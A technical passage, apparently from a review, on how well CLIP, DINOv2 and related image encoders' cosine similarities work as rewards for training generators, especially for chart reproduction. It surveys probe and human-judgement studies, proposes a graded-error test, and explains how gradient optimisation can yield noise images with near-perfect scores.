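Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that such failures follow from the geometry of the embedding space, so that better training could not remove them. They suppose that the encoders can put every image and text in the best available position, that all embeddings have length one, and that the score is the cosine. They then set out four conditions for a good space:

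1. The cosines identify the objects in an image. Two images of the same object with different attributes or in different places are closer to each other than to an image of another object.
2. A red car beside a black ball has a different embedding from a black car beside a red ball.
3. Images with the same objects in different places or arrangements have different embeddings, and images that share an arrangement are closer than images that don't.
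4. A text and its negation are far apart, while two negated texts are closer than the two originals.

Kang and colleagues claim that a space that meets the first condition can't meet any of the others. They start with an image of two objects. The image's embedding should have a high cosine with the embedding of each of these objects and a low cosine with those of all other objects. They treat finding this embedding as an optimisation problem and assume that the embeddings of all objects add up to roughly zero. The best embedding for the image is then the sum of the two objects' embeddings, scaled to length one.

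Next come the attributes. Making a car red moves its embedding slightly towards the text embedding of "red". If we write this as car + 0.3 red and ignore the scaling, a red car and a black ball together give:

car + 0.3 red + ball + 0.3 black

An image of a black car and a red ball adds the same four terms as an image of a red car and a black ball, only in a different order, so the two images have the same embedding. This requires each attribute to shift the embeddings of both objects equally. Kang and colleagues therefore choose objects for which the attribute is equally typical. For example, "red" suits a car about as well as a ball. They add that small random deviations don't change the result.

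One way to model spatial relations is to split an image's embedding into a large part for the objects and a small part, at right angles to the first, for their arrangement. If an image shares an object's location with a second image and the relation between the objects with a third, the dot products of its small part with theirs must be equal in size and opposite in sign. So if sharing a location brings the first two images closer, sharing a relation must push the first and third apart.

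For negation, they derive that "not x" must point in the opposite direction to "x". But reversing two vectors leaves the angle between them unchanged, so "not a cat" and "not a dog" are no closer than "a cat" and "a dog". They should be closer, because both negated phrases describe nearly everything. This failure affects rewards that compare an image with a prompt, but not those that compare two renders.

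Two steps in the argument are open to doubt. Kang and colleagues justify the zero sum by saying that random vectors in many dimensions are spread symmetrically. That makes the average of many such vectors close to zero, but not their sum. For example, 100 independent random unit vectors typically add up to a vector of length about 10. The sum is zero only if the encoder arranges the objects evenly around zero, and CLIP embeddings share an offset.

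The other doubt concerns the optimisation. The first condition only requires some cosines to be larger than others, so embeddings can deviate slightly from the exact sum. Suppose that car, ball, red and black are four directions at right angles, and we add a fifth coordinate that is +0.1 when the car is red and −0.1 when the ball is red. The objects are as easy to identify as before, but the two images now have different embeddings. Their cosine is 0.991, an angle of just under 8 degrees. The geometry therefore allows an encoder to record which object is red, but it also suggests why the difference might barely change the angle.

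### Information that the angle leaves out

In that example, the sign of the fifth coordinate is always enough to determine which object is red. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read one property from a fixed encoder's embeddings, can use this coordinate by giving it a large weight, even if its values are small. The cosine uses the coordinates without reweighting them, so a property can be present in the features and detectable by a probe but still have little effect on the angle.

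*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) measured both for CLIP, using computer-generated scenes with two objects, some with simple shapes and some with animals. In the cosine test, CLIP had to choose between a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped, such as "an orange square and a blue triangle" against "a blue square and an orange triangle". It chose correctly 56%, 51% and 50% of the time on three datasets, where guessing gives 50%.

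They then trained a linear probe for each kind of object to predict that object's attribute from the image embedding alone. The probes were right in 96%, 99% and 95% of cases, compared with 12% to 25% for guessing. Each combination of object and attribute appeared only in the training data or only in the test data, so the probes couldn't succeed by memorising combinations. As a further check, Koishigarina and colleagues trained an encoder to detect attributes without linking them to objects, and probes on its image embeddings reached only 66%. These results are strong evidence that real CLIP embeddings keep the information that Kang and colleagues argue they must lose.

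The poor choice of captions partly reflects a mismatch between CLIP's image and text encoders, because applying a linear map to the text embeddings improved the choice. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) reports a similar effect in shape searches with SigLIP, another encoder trained on images and text. Plain similarity put a correct image first in 3.5% of searches, and a fitted linear map raised this to 72.3%. Comparing two images avoids this mismatch because both go through the same encoder.

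Kang and colleagues' remedy also relies on information CLIP already has. They keep CLIP fixed, compute the cosine between every word token and every image patch, and train a small network to score the resulting grid. On WhatsUp, a test of spatial relations, CLIP's ordinary cosine scored 30.5% and the trained network scored 63.7%, where guessing would score 25%. Success with a trained readout shows only that the encoder has not discarded the property, so a reward based on a plain cosine may still fail to measure it.

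### Objects, identity and layout

Both encoders handle object categories well. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L-14 correctly labels 75.5% of ImageNet photographs using only the class names, and Herzog and Wang's cat and dog searches worked well with either encoder. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026), which compares neural networks with brains, describes DINOv2's CLS token as strong on categories but weak on attributes that captions name. Only three of the 15 attributes it lists passed a preliminary check: whether something is alive, its real size, and whether one could move through it.

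Telling apart members of one category is harder, and in *DreamBooth* the original DINO agreed with human ratings more closely than CLIP did. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) compares newer encoders on screenshots of 73 small-business sites. SigLIP 2 scored the pages as nearly alike, and its ranking of how original each site was correlated only moderately with DINOv3's (0.44). The paper attributes this to SigLIP 2 being trained partly on captions, since the pages share a topic and differ mostly in style. People had not yet rated the pairs, so we can't tell which encoder better matches what a viewer would notice.

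In the caption test's categories for parts and their layout, CLIP got three of 15 pairs right for structure and two of 15 for the presence of specific features. Its shape errors also follow a pattern. In *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering*, CLIP most often confused pentagons with hexagons, and it also mixed up stars and triangles. A reward that must distinguish plot markers may have the same problem.

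In *Same Space or Not*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) edited 3D scenes directly, which gives better control than searching through photographs. Each of their 1,000 questions shows four views of a room, and in one view they have swapped, moved, rotated, mirrored, deleted or altered something. Picking the view whose CLIP embedding had the lowest average cosine to the others gave the right answer in about 19% to 22% of cases, below the 25% expected from guessing. Some unedited views hide or reveal objects by design, so they can easily look like the odd one out. The low score suggests that camera movement changes the angle between CLIP embeddings more than the edits do. Comparing charts for a reward is easier because it involves no camera movement.

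Systems far more complex than a cosine comparison also have trouble noticing that an object has moved. GPT-6 Astra Pro, the best model that Cao and colleagues tested, found 92% of swapped objects but 27% of moved ones, while people found 97% and 72%.

The features do encode position. *Sophon* (2026) reports that linear probes on DINOv2 and SigLIP identified the direction between objects with about 85% accuracy, matching probes on CLIP. The probes worked best on the middle layers, but a reward usually uses the last layer's embedding, where position may be harder to read.

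*On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning* (2026) gives some evidence that position also affects DINOv2's embedding. It tested how well a linear map predicts a shifted image's embedding from the original image's embedding. For a horizontal shift of 10 pixels, the best angle-preserving map explained 51% of the variation. An angle-preserving map can leave every embedding unchanged, so the best one would have explained 100% if the embedding ignored the shift. The shift therefore changes the embedding, but this result doesn't give the size of the angle between the two embeddings.

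The evidence is thinnest for counting. CLIP matched three of the 15 pairs that differed in number, and the best CLIP-type model matched six. DINOv2's CLS token might be less sensitive to number because training pushes its output for a small crop to match its output for a large crop, which often shows more objects. This is a guess based on the training method. An easy test would be to remove one bar from a chart and compute the angle between the embeddings of the two versions.

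### Colour and texture

*Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) trained linear probes for colour on five encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed visible colour from the images, so the probes had relied on colour information in the features. The probes were trained on the average of the patch tokens, and a CLS token may behave differently. Probes by Koishigarina and colleagues show that CLIP's image embedding even records which object has which colour.

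In the caption test, OpenAI's 224-pixel CLIP also did better on colour than on any other kind of difference, as expected from training on captions that name colours. For DINOv2, the colour changes in training should make the angle less sensitive to shade, but probes can't confirm this because they measure only whether colour information is present in the embedding. Swapping the colours of two data series in a chart would be a useful test, since it makes the legend wrong but hardly changes the overall mix of colours.

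Encoders trained with text may also be better at predicting more general judgements of appearance. *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (2026) trained probes to predict ratings of attributes such as vivid colour. DINOv3 gave the lowest correlations on nearly all of these attributes, behind the multimodal models Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3.

Tests of texture cover artificial patterns more than surfaces such as wood or cloth. *Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP* (2025) found that adding noise to an image affected CLIP's embeddings differently from blurring it, changing its perspective, or shifting, scaling and rotating it together. The paper doesn't separate the effect of an object's texture from that of picture quality. Tests with stripes and patterned backgrounds give a clearer result and are also relevant to fine lines.

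### Rotation and viewpoint

In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) measured how the angle responds to rotation by rotating images of written characters and computing the cosine between the embeddings of the original and rotated versions. The characters were black on white, which avoids most of the confusion from changing backgrounds. For CLIP and DINOv2, they used the CLS token as the embedding.

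All the encoders gave high cosines for rotations of up to 30 degrees and lower ones beyond that. DINOv2's cosine fell most, especially for printed letters in Times New Roman, while SigLIP's stayed relatively high. This fits their training methods, since DINOv2's augmentations don't include rotation and SigLIP learns from captions, which seldom mention a slight tilt. For some handwritten scripts, the cosine rose and fell as the angle grew, so a character rotated further could have a higher cosine than one rotated less.

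DINOv2's cosine similarity falls more steeply than CLIP's under rotation, but that alone doesn't show that DINOv2 is better at detecting a wrong rotation. The encoders have different scales, and DINOv2's cosine might fall just as steeply for a harmless change. A more useful test would compare a wrong rotation with a permitted variation within one encoder, which Qiu and colleagues did not do here.

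The patch tokens also respond strongly to orientation. In *What DINO saw* (2026), a linear readout used DINOv2's patch features to divide images into labelled regions. Its average overlap with the correct regions was 0.762 on ordinary images, but fell to 0.476 on images turned upside down and 0.456 on images turned by 90 degrees, even though the researchers had moved the patch features back to their original places before the readout. The score was still 0.760 when they shifted the image so that the part pushed off one edge reappeared at the opposite edge. The readout had learned only from upright images, so part of the fall may come from the readout rather than from information missing from the features.

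Changing the viewpoint alters a picture more than rotating it in the image plane, because parts of the object disappear and others come into view. *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning* reports that a general linear map explained 43% to 45% of the variation in DINOv2's embeddings after a rotation in the image plane, but only 27% to 36% after an object turned in depth. The embeddings therefore change in a less regular way when an object turns in depth, though this does not show that they change by a larger amount. In the caption test, CLIP matched two of the 15 viewpoint pairs.

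### Written text and fine lines

CLIP did worst on written text in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, getting one pair in 15 right. Encoders trained without captions have no clear advantage here. *RADIO1D* (2026) compares SigLIP 2 with DINOv3 and reports that DINOv3 underperforms at reading text, although the features of its neighbouring patches closely follow an image's layout. This weakness is serious in practice because axis labels and legends are among the most important things for a chart reward to check.

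Some of the difficulty comes from image size. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) attached versions of SigLIP 2 to a language model and tested them on questions about images. One version received 512-pixel images, divided into 1,024 patches, and another of the same model size received 224-pixel images, divided into 256. The larger images raised the score on documents from 15.7 to 26.2 and the score on text in photographs from 37.6 to 47.8. The score on charts rose only from 12.7 to 14.1, and no version did well. Because a trained language model processes the features, these results show what the features contain but don't measure the angle between embeddings.

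The same reduction in size also fades thin lines. Shrinking a chart from 1,200 pixels wide to 224 reduces a two-pixel line to about 0.4 of a pixel. A black line on white turns grey, and a pale grid line almost vanishes before the encoder receives the image.

Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, tested how 45 encoders respond to faint patterns and compared the results with measurements of human vision. The encoders included variants of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. Their score was the angular distance divided by 180 degrees, which agreed with the human data better than the other distances they tried. They computed it from the whole grid of features joined into one long vector, so it keeps information about position that a CLS token may lose.

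Six of the nine tests measured contrast detection. Each compared a plain field with a faint pattern, usually a small patch of stripes, while varying the pattern's contrast and one other quantity, such as stripe width, brightness or patch size. No encoder matched the human sensitivity curve for stripe width, though DINOv2 responded most strongly to stripes of medium width, as people do. OpenCLIP responded erratically. All the models lost sensitivity in dim images faster than people do.

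Two further tests measured masking, in which a background pattern makes another pattern harder to see. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP both came close to the human results. In the last test, which compared the apparent strength of clearly visible stripes of different widths, only these two encoders roughly followed human judgments. Cai and colleagues found DINOv2 the closest to human vision overall. OpenCLIP variants differed widely from one another, and larger ones were not reliably better.

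They suggest that the encoders do better on masking because photographs often contain overlapping patterns but rarely contain barely visible patterns on plain backgrounds. Many charts consist of thin marks on a plain background, so a pale grid line or a faint error bar is the kind of pattern on which the encoders agree least with people. However, the tests used stripes and noise, and a single line in a chart may behave differently. Matching human vision is also only a partial guide for a reward, because a user may care about a line that is hard to see.

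### The properties side by side

The table separates what the features contain from what changes the cosine. "Open" means none of the works above measured the property for that encoder. The counts out of 15 come from the caption test with OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L-14 on 224-pixel images, so they are only indirect evidence about the angle between two image embeddings.

| Property | CLIP | DINOv2 | Evidence |
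|---|---|---|---|
| Object category | Strong | Strong | Photograph labelling for CLIP; cat and dog searches by Herzog and Wang for both |
| Identity within a category | Follows human ratings less closely than the original DINO | Open | *DreamBooth* |
| Parts and layout | 3 of 15 on structure; camera movement seems to outweigh edits to a scene | Open | *Eyes Wide Shut?*; Cao and colleagues |
| Position | Present in the features; 2 of 15 | Present in the features; a 10-pixel shift changes the embedding, size of the angle open | *Sophon*; *Eyes Wide Shut?*; *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning* |
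| Count | 3 of 15 | Open | *Eyes Wide Shut?* |
| Colour | Present in the features, including which object has which colour; 8 of 15 | Present in the features; effect on the angle open | *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*; Koishigarina and colleagues; *Eyes Wide Shut?* |
| Texture | OpenCLIP close to human vision on patterned backgrounds; real surfaces open | Close to human vision on patterned backgrounds; real surfaces open | Cai and colleagues |
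| Orientation | Cosine falls as a character turns; 2 of 15 | Cosine falls most steeply | Qiu and colleagues; *Eyes Wide Shut?* |
| Viewpoint | 2 of 15 | Embedding changes irregularly; size of the angle open | *Eyes Wide Shut?*; *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning* |
| Written text | 1 of 15 | Open; DINOv3 is weak at reading text | *Eyes Wide Shut?*; *RADIO1D* |
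| Fine lines | OpenCLIP erratic on faint stripes; lines in charts open | Partly like human vision on faint stripes; lines in charts open | Cai and colleagues |

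## Testing the score before training on it

Many entries in that table are open, but a developer can fill them in for one encoder and one kind of image before training. This requires a set of reference images, a way to alter them, and the same scoring code that training will use. Resizing, cropping and the choice of vector all affect the score, so results from slightly different code may not hold in training. For example, the DINO reward that Liu and colleagues used for comparison cuts large images into pieces before scoring them, and a test on whole images could give quite different cosines.

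### Floor, ceiling and graded errors

Charts suit this test well, because anyone who edits the code behind a chart knows exactly what changed. With a hundred or so charts of the kind that training will use, the procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the cosine between each chart and an unrelated one. These scores are the floor. The partner should also be a chart, because a photograph would give a lower figure that has no bearing on training.
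2. Redraw each chart in ways the user would accept, such as another font, slightly thicker lines, a different resolution or a shift of a few pixels. The cosines between these versions and the original are the ceiling, the range of scores that a correct attempt can expect.
3. Introduce one error at a time, in graded sizes. Make one bar 5% too tall, then 20%, then 50%. In separate versions, remove a bar, swap two colours or change an axis label.
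4. For each kind and size of error, count how often the harmless versions of a chart score higher than the wrong version. A score that cannot detect the error would manage this about half the time or less.
5. Let the model that will be trained draw each chart several times. Rank the attempts by how correct they are, and count how often the score puts two attempts in the right order.

The floor helps to interpret a single score. If unrelated charts have a cosine of 0.90, an attempt that scores 0.95 is only halfway from an unrelated chart to an identical copy. A shared offset can raise the floor without changing any ranking, so a high floor alone is not a reason to reject an encoder. The more important test is whether errors lower the score more than harmless changes do.

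The user has to decide what counts as harmless. A wrong font is an error for someone reproducing a company's house style but not for someone recovering the data from a scanned report.

Inserted errors isolate one cause and cover faults that are rare early in training. The model's own attempts show which faults will come up in training and how often. Liu and colleagues used both kinds of error to build training data for Visual-ERM, their proposed reward model. Strong models inserted predefined types of error into correct code, and weaker models made their own mistakes while attempting the task.

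### An example with invented numbers

All the cosines in this example are invented. The reference is a bar chart whose y-axis runs from 0 to 200.

| Version of the chart | Correct? | Cosine with the original | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated chart | No | 0.620 | 51.7° |
| Different font | Yes | 0.981 | 11.2° |
| Thicker lines | Yes | 0.993 | 6.8° |
| Shifted by four pixels | Yes | 0.995 | 5.7° |
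| Higher resolution | Yes | 0.997 | 4.4° |
| Top axis label reads 2,000 instead of 200 | No | 0.996 | 5.1° |
| One bar 5% too tall | No | 0.998 | 3.6° |
| One bar 20% too tall | No | 0.992 | 7.3° |
| One bar 50% too tall | No | 0.975 | 12.8° |
| One bar missing | No | 0.958 | 16.7° |

The wrong axis label lowers the cosine by 0.004, and the change of font lowers it by 0.019, almost five times as much. This is plausible for an encoder that reads text poorly, because a new font alters every letter and digit in the chart, while the error adds a single zero.

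The score handles errors in bar height better, because the cosine falls steadily as the error grows. But a bar has to be 50% too tall before the chart scores below every harmless version. A chart with a bar 20% too tall still scores above the correct chart in a different font.

Pairing each of the four harmless versions with each of the five errors gives 20 comparisons, and the harmless version wins 12 of them. The results vary widely by error, with the harmless version winning all four comparisons against the missing bar but only one of four against the wrong label. A developer should therefore report each kind of error separately.

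Suppose a GRPO group contains four attempts: the chart with the wrong label (score 0.996), the one with thicker lines (0.993), the one in a different font (0.981) and the one with the missing bar (0.958). Their standardised advantages are +0.94, +0.74, −0.07 and −1.61. Training would make the chart with the wrong label more probable and the correct chart in a different font slightly less probable.

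If the developer can use the same font in the references and the attempts, the largest source of harmless variation disappears. The lowest harmless score then rises to 0.993, which is high enough to separate harmless changes from the bar that is 20% too tall. The wrong label still scores 0.996, so the reward would need a separate check of the text.

### Which of two images is more alike?

No code records how closely a generated dog resembles the original, so a developer needs people to rank the candidates. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) notes that people struggle to score the similarity of image pairs consistently, so it collects relative comparisons, each of which names an aspect such as lighting, pose or background. For a chart, the developer could ask people which of two attempts shows the data more faithfully.

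Existing ratings can also supply such comparisons. *DiffSim* (2024) takes an original image and two generated versions from Dreambench++, a set of rated images, and treats the version with the higher human rating as closer to the original. A similarity score passes on that triplet if it is higher for that version. This test resembles the comparisons within a GRPO group.

For *DreamSim* (2023), Fu, Tamir and colleagues collected comparisons of this kind using images generated by Stable Diffusion. The three images in each triplet came from one prompt, which named a category such as a flower or a food. Paid participants chose which of two images was more similar to the third, the reference. The researchers started with 100,000 triplets and collected votes in up to ten rounds, dropping a triplet once participants disagreed. The resulting dataset, NIGHTS, contains 20,019 triplets with an average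 of seven unanimous votes each.

The images in a triplet differ in attributes such as pose, perspective, foreground colour, number of items and object shape. Fu and colleagues then measured how often various scores agreed with people's choice of image. For the encoders, the score was the cosine between CLS tokens, or between the final image embeddings for CLIP and OpenCLIP. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time.

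| Score | Agreement with people on the NIGHTS test triplets |
|---|---|
| PSNR, a measure of pixel error | 57.1% |
| CLIP, best version tested | 83.1% |
| OpenCLIP, best version tested | 87.6% |
| DINO, best version tested | 90.1% |
| CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO joined, without tuning | 90.8% |
| The same three joined and tuned on NIGHTS (DreamSim) | 96.2% |

DreamSim's tuning penalises a triplet unless the image people preferred is closer to the reference than the other image by at least 0.05 in cosine distance. Joining the encoders without tuning improved on DINO by less than one percentage point, so most of DreamSim's advantage over DINO comes from the human choices.

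These rates describe clear cases, because Fu and colleagues removed about four-fifths of the triplets for lack of agreement. Even so, the best DINO model chose wrongly on one in ten of the triplets where everyone had made the same choice. Late in training, rollouts may differ far less than the images in NIGHTS, so agreement could be lower. The table also covers only the original DINO, so it doesn't give the agreement rate for the DINOv2 version of DreamSim that Rodriguez and colleagues describe.

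Several properties change at once in a NIGHTS triplet, so it is hard to tell which of them a score fails to reflect. Fu and colleagues tested this by altering the images and checking whether DreamSim's ranking of the candidates changed. Mirroring the reference had the least effect, while removing colour, shading or structure had more. Mirroring could still lower both candidates' scores without changing their order, so this result doesn't show that a mirrored image would get a high score. A graded-error test would measure any drop directly.

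Fu and colleagues also ran a second test, in which participants saw images for half a second each and judged whether two of them were identical. Scores that matched people's judgments on the first task tended to match them on this one too. Noticing any difference is closer to what a chart reward must do, but judgments made after half a second are a poor standard for charts, because a reader takes longer than that to check the axis labels.

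### Which of three images is the odd one out?

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) uses a task in which people see three images, none of them a reference, and pick the one that fits least well. Their choice implies that the other two are the most similar pair. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the work's publication in *Nature* that November.

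Muttenthaler and colleagues' new dataset, Levels, contains choices by 473 people on three kinds of triplet. Some triplets mix very different categories, some stay within one category, and some test the boundaries between categories. Guessing gives the right answer a third of the time. To measure how much people agree, they compared each person's choice with the majority choice of the others.

| Triplets | DINOv2, base-sized model | The same model after alignment | Agreement among people |
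|---|---|---|---|
| Very different categories | 57.4% | 68.6% | 61.9% |
| Within one category | 57.7% | About 62% | 65.9% |

The aligned model can exceed the agreement among people because the test compares it with the majority choice, from which individuals often differ.

The alignment starts from a "teacher", a SigLIP encoder with an added linear map. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted that map to human odd-one-out choices on photographs of 1,854 objects. They then used the teacher to label many triplets of ImageNet photographs, and trained DINOv2 and other encoders further to reproduce the teacher's similarities. The method uses dot products rather than cosines.

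Before alignment, one image classifier placed lizards close to some plants because they had similar textures, colours or backgrounds; afterwards, it placed them closer to other animals. This helps someone sorting photographs by meaning, but a reward for copying a picture may need to reflect texture and background. Alignment also tends to move images of the same category closer together, and a reward usually compares two such images. Agreement within categories also rose, so the change need not be harmful, but the developer should repeat the graded-error test on the aligned encoder.

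The effect of tuning a model on human choices also depends on the task people performed. Fu and colleagues found that tuning on NIGHTS improved agreement with people on small distorted image patches but reduced it on the odd-one-out choices among object photographs. Muttenthaler and colleagues caution that perfect agreement with people may not always be desirable in a technical system.

### Is this image real?

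*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) compared encoders as tools for evaluating image generators as a whole. More than 1,000 participants saw images one at a time, either from one of 41 generators or from the training data, and judged whether each was real or fake. They gave 207,000 responses. A generator did well if people often mistook its images for real ones.

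The automatic measure was the Fréchet distance, which compares two sets of embeddings by their averages and spread. Researchers usually compute it with Inception-V3, an older network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and call the result FID. Stein and colleagues found that FID correlated strongly with human judgements only on CIFAR-10, the simplest of their four datasets. FID often ranked GANs, an older type of image generator, above diffusion models whose images people found more realistic. Replacing Inception-V3 with the large DINOv2 model restored the correlation, and Stein and colleagues recommend that encoder.

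This is evidence that DINOv2's features are useful for judging images, but it doesn't test the angle between an output and its reference. The participants never saw a reference, so a flawless photograph of the wrong dog would count as realistic. A reward also has to score each rollout separately, whereas a distance between sets of 50,000 images can rank generators correctly even when the scores of individual images are unreliable, because the errors average out over many images.

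The choice of task also matters for DreamSim. It reached 96.2% agreement with human judgements on NIGHTS, but Stein and colleagues found that the Fréchet distance computed from its embeddings matched people's judgements of realism poorly on ImageNet.

| Work | What people judged | What a good result leaves open for a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Which of two images is more similar to a reference | Small errors, and errors that people notice only on close reading |
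| Muttenthaler and colleagues | Which of three images is the odd one out | Fidelity to one particular picture |
| Stein and colleagues | Whether a single image is real or fake | Any comparison with a reference |

### Using VisualCritic-RewardBench to test an angle

Unlike these three studies, VisualCritic-RewardBench, which Liu and colleagues released with Visual-ERM, includes charts. Of its 1,335 pairs of images, 595 are charts, 442 are vector graphics and 298 are tables. Each pair consists of an original and a faulty version, with a list of the discrepancies between them. The list gives the type, location and severity of each discrepancy, and a description in words.

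Liu and colleagues began with about 4,500 candidate pairs. Three commercial models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) annotated them independently, and reviewers with doctoral-level training merged the annotations and discarded unclear cases. GPT-5-mini had also labelled Visual-ERM's training data, so the benchmark may somewhat favour Visual-ERM.

| Images | Annotated discrepancies |
|---|---|
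| Charts | 619 in style, 462 in data, 231 in text, 62 in structure |
| Tables | 884 in text, 284 in numbers, 185 in layout |
| Vector graphics | 360 in shape, 218 in structure, 151 in style, 12 in text or symbols |

Liu and colleagues built the benchmark for models that describe errors. A language model judges which of the reported errors match those on the list. An angle can't be scored this way because it doesn't identify individual errors, but the benchmark has a second measure that would work. A program adds up the severities that the tested model assigns to the errors in each pair, then computes how well these totals correlate with the annotated totals. A developer could replace the model's totals with the angles and check whether the angle grows with the annotated total. A rank correlation would suit this better than the benchmark's Pearson correlation, because the angle need not grow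 in proportion to severity.

In Liu and colleagues' main results, Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest overall correlation, at 0.59, and Visual-ERM has 0.58. An angular distance with a correlation of about 0.6 would match these models at judging total severity, though newer models may do better.

The developer should compute the correlation separately for charts, tables and vector graphics. GPT-4o's correlation was about 0.5 on each but 0.57 overall, whereas Visual-ERM's was at least about 0.6 on each and slightly lower overall. The overall figure is therefore not an average of the other three, and probably comes from pooling all the pairs, which mixes in differences between the kinds of image. Pooling could distort an angle's correlation in the same way if, say, tables generally had smaller angles than charts.

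The benchmark covers only part of the procedure. Its charts have 2.3 annotated discrepancies on average, so only the pairs with a single discrepancy can link a change in the angle to one cause. The developer also has to add harmless versions of the originals, for example by shifting or rescaling them slightly, and check that these score higher than the faulty versions. Of the chart discrepancies, 45% concern style, and a user may regard some of these as harmless. Removing those before computing the correlation would give a fairer test of a reward meant to preserve the data.

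### Why passing is not enough

If the angle alone is supposed to catch an error and it fails the test on that error, that is a good reason not to train on it. Passing is weaker evidence, because the test covers outputs made before training, and training changes which outputs the model produces.

For example, suppose that one attempt in 1,000 has a serious flaw that the encoder misses, and still scores 0.999. A test on 200 attempts has an 82% chance of including no such attempts. A training step with 2,048 rollouts, as in Rodriguez and colleagues' work, would include about two. If both score above their group's average, training makes such attempts more likely, and the flaw can become common over many steps.

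Training favours the highest-scoring outputs, and a high accuracy in the test can also hide a high error rate among them. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts, of which 50 are correct and 950 are faulty. All the correct attempts score above 0.99, but so do 19 of the faulty ones. A pass mark of 0.99 would then classify 98% of all attempts correctly, yet 19 of the 69 attempts above it, or 28%, would be faulty.

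A developer can look for such cases before training by generating several hundred attempts at each chart, sorting them by score and inspecting the top few. This finds only flaws that the starting model already produces occasionally. Training can introduce new ones, so the developer still has to inspect outputs during the run.

The study by Stein and colleagues has a related limitation. For each generator, they used the version and settings with the lowest FID, a score researchers had competed on for years, but nobody had selected the generators for DINOv2 distance. Stein and colleagues attribute FID's poor agreement with human judgements to Inception-V3's features, and their other analyses support this. But some of the disagreement may come from selecting for FID, in which case DINOv2's agreement with human judgements could also weaken once developers optimise for it.

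## Following the gradient of the similarity

Nobody made the images in those tests by maximising the score. Following the gradient optimises the score much harder than sorting a model's attempts, because a program can take hundreds of steps. When the gradient runs back through the encoder to the finished picture, the result is often noise with a nearly perfect score. Developers also use the gradient inside a generator, where it pulls hidden features towards DINOv2 patch tokens of real images while the generator learns to remove noise from those images. This has made training much faster and rarely produces such noise.

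### From pixels to an update

Take an image x of 224 by 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, it consists of 150,528 numbers. The smaller CLIP models turn it into an embedding of 512 numbers. One step of the optimisation works as follows:

1. The encoder computes the embedding u, and the program takes its cosine with the target embedding v.
2. The program computes the gradient of the cosine with respect to u, which turns u towards v. Call this gradient g.
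3. Backpropagation multiplies g by the transpose of the encoder's Jacobian J. This is a table of 512 rows and 150,528 columns that records how fast each embedding coordinate changes with each pixel value. The product Jᵀg has one number for every pixel value.
4. The program adds a small multiple of Jᵀg to the image and starts again. If a generator drew the image, one more multiplication turns the pixel gradient into a gradient for the generator's weights.

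None of these steps favours images that look like photographs or charts. The score depends on only 512 numbers, and J has one row for each, so at least 150,016 independent directions of pixel change leave the embedding the same to first order. These directions span the null space of J. The null space changes with the image, but following it from one image to the next traces out a huge set of images with the same embedding. Some of them may be natural pictures, but most probably look like noise, because most arrays of pixel values do.

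The null space explains why such images exist, but not why the gradient leads to them, because the gradient has no component along directions that leave the embedding unchanged. The directions that do change the embedding explain where the gradient leads. J can be split into pairs of a pixel pattern and the embedding direction it affects. Each pair has a gain, which measures how far a small amount of the pattern moves the embedding. The gradient contains each pattern in proportion to its gain.

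Suppose one pattern slightly enlarges a dog's ear and has a gain of 1, while another looks like faint static and has a gain of 10. If moving the embedding in either pattern's direction would help equally, the gradient contains ten times as much static as ear. Each unit of static also moves the embedding ten times as far, so the static contributes 100 times as much to the improvement as the ear change does. The gradient is therefore weighted toward the patterns the encoder is most sensitive to, and people may see nothing meaningful in them.

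### Unlike images with nearly the same embedding

Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, used gradients to alter a photograph until its embedding almost matched that of an unrelated picture. They minimised the squared distance between the two embeddings, which is stricter than raising the cosine because the lengths have to match as well. The altered photograph looked unchanged to a person, and they multiplied the pixel differences by 50 to make them visible in print.

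Their examples use ImageBind, a model built on CLIP that places images, text and other data in one embedding space. The unmodified model classified the altered photographs according to their new embeddings, and Salman and colleagues report the same outcome for every image they tried. With a visual reward, a completely wrong picture can therefore score close to 1. A correct output could also get a low score, because two pictures that people can't tell apart can have very different embeddings.

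These altered photographs still show their original subject because the search started from a photograph and barely changed it. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from noise instead and adjusted the pixels until a network's activations at a chosen layer matched those for a natural image. They called the result a model metamer, after the term for physically different stimuli that people perceive as the same. They then asked people to name what the metamers showed.

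People could usually recognise metamers made from a network's early layers but not most of those made from its late layers, even though the network still classified them correctly. Other networks often failed to recognise them too, so a network's insensitivities are largely specific to that network. Training a network on adversarially altered images made its metamers easier for people to recognise. A reward usually takes its embedding from the last layer, where this mismatch with human perception was large.

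### Comparing directions instead of positions

Changing the target can make the gradient harder to exploit. In *StyleGAN-NADA*, Gal, Patashnik and colleagues (2021) used CLIP to retrain an image generator from a short text, for example to produce sketches instead of photographs. The obvious loss, which they call global, is the cosine distance between a generated image and the text that describes the new style. The generator can reduce this loss through small pixel changes that don't produce a sketch, or by returning the same low-loss image for every input.

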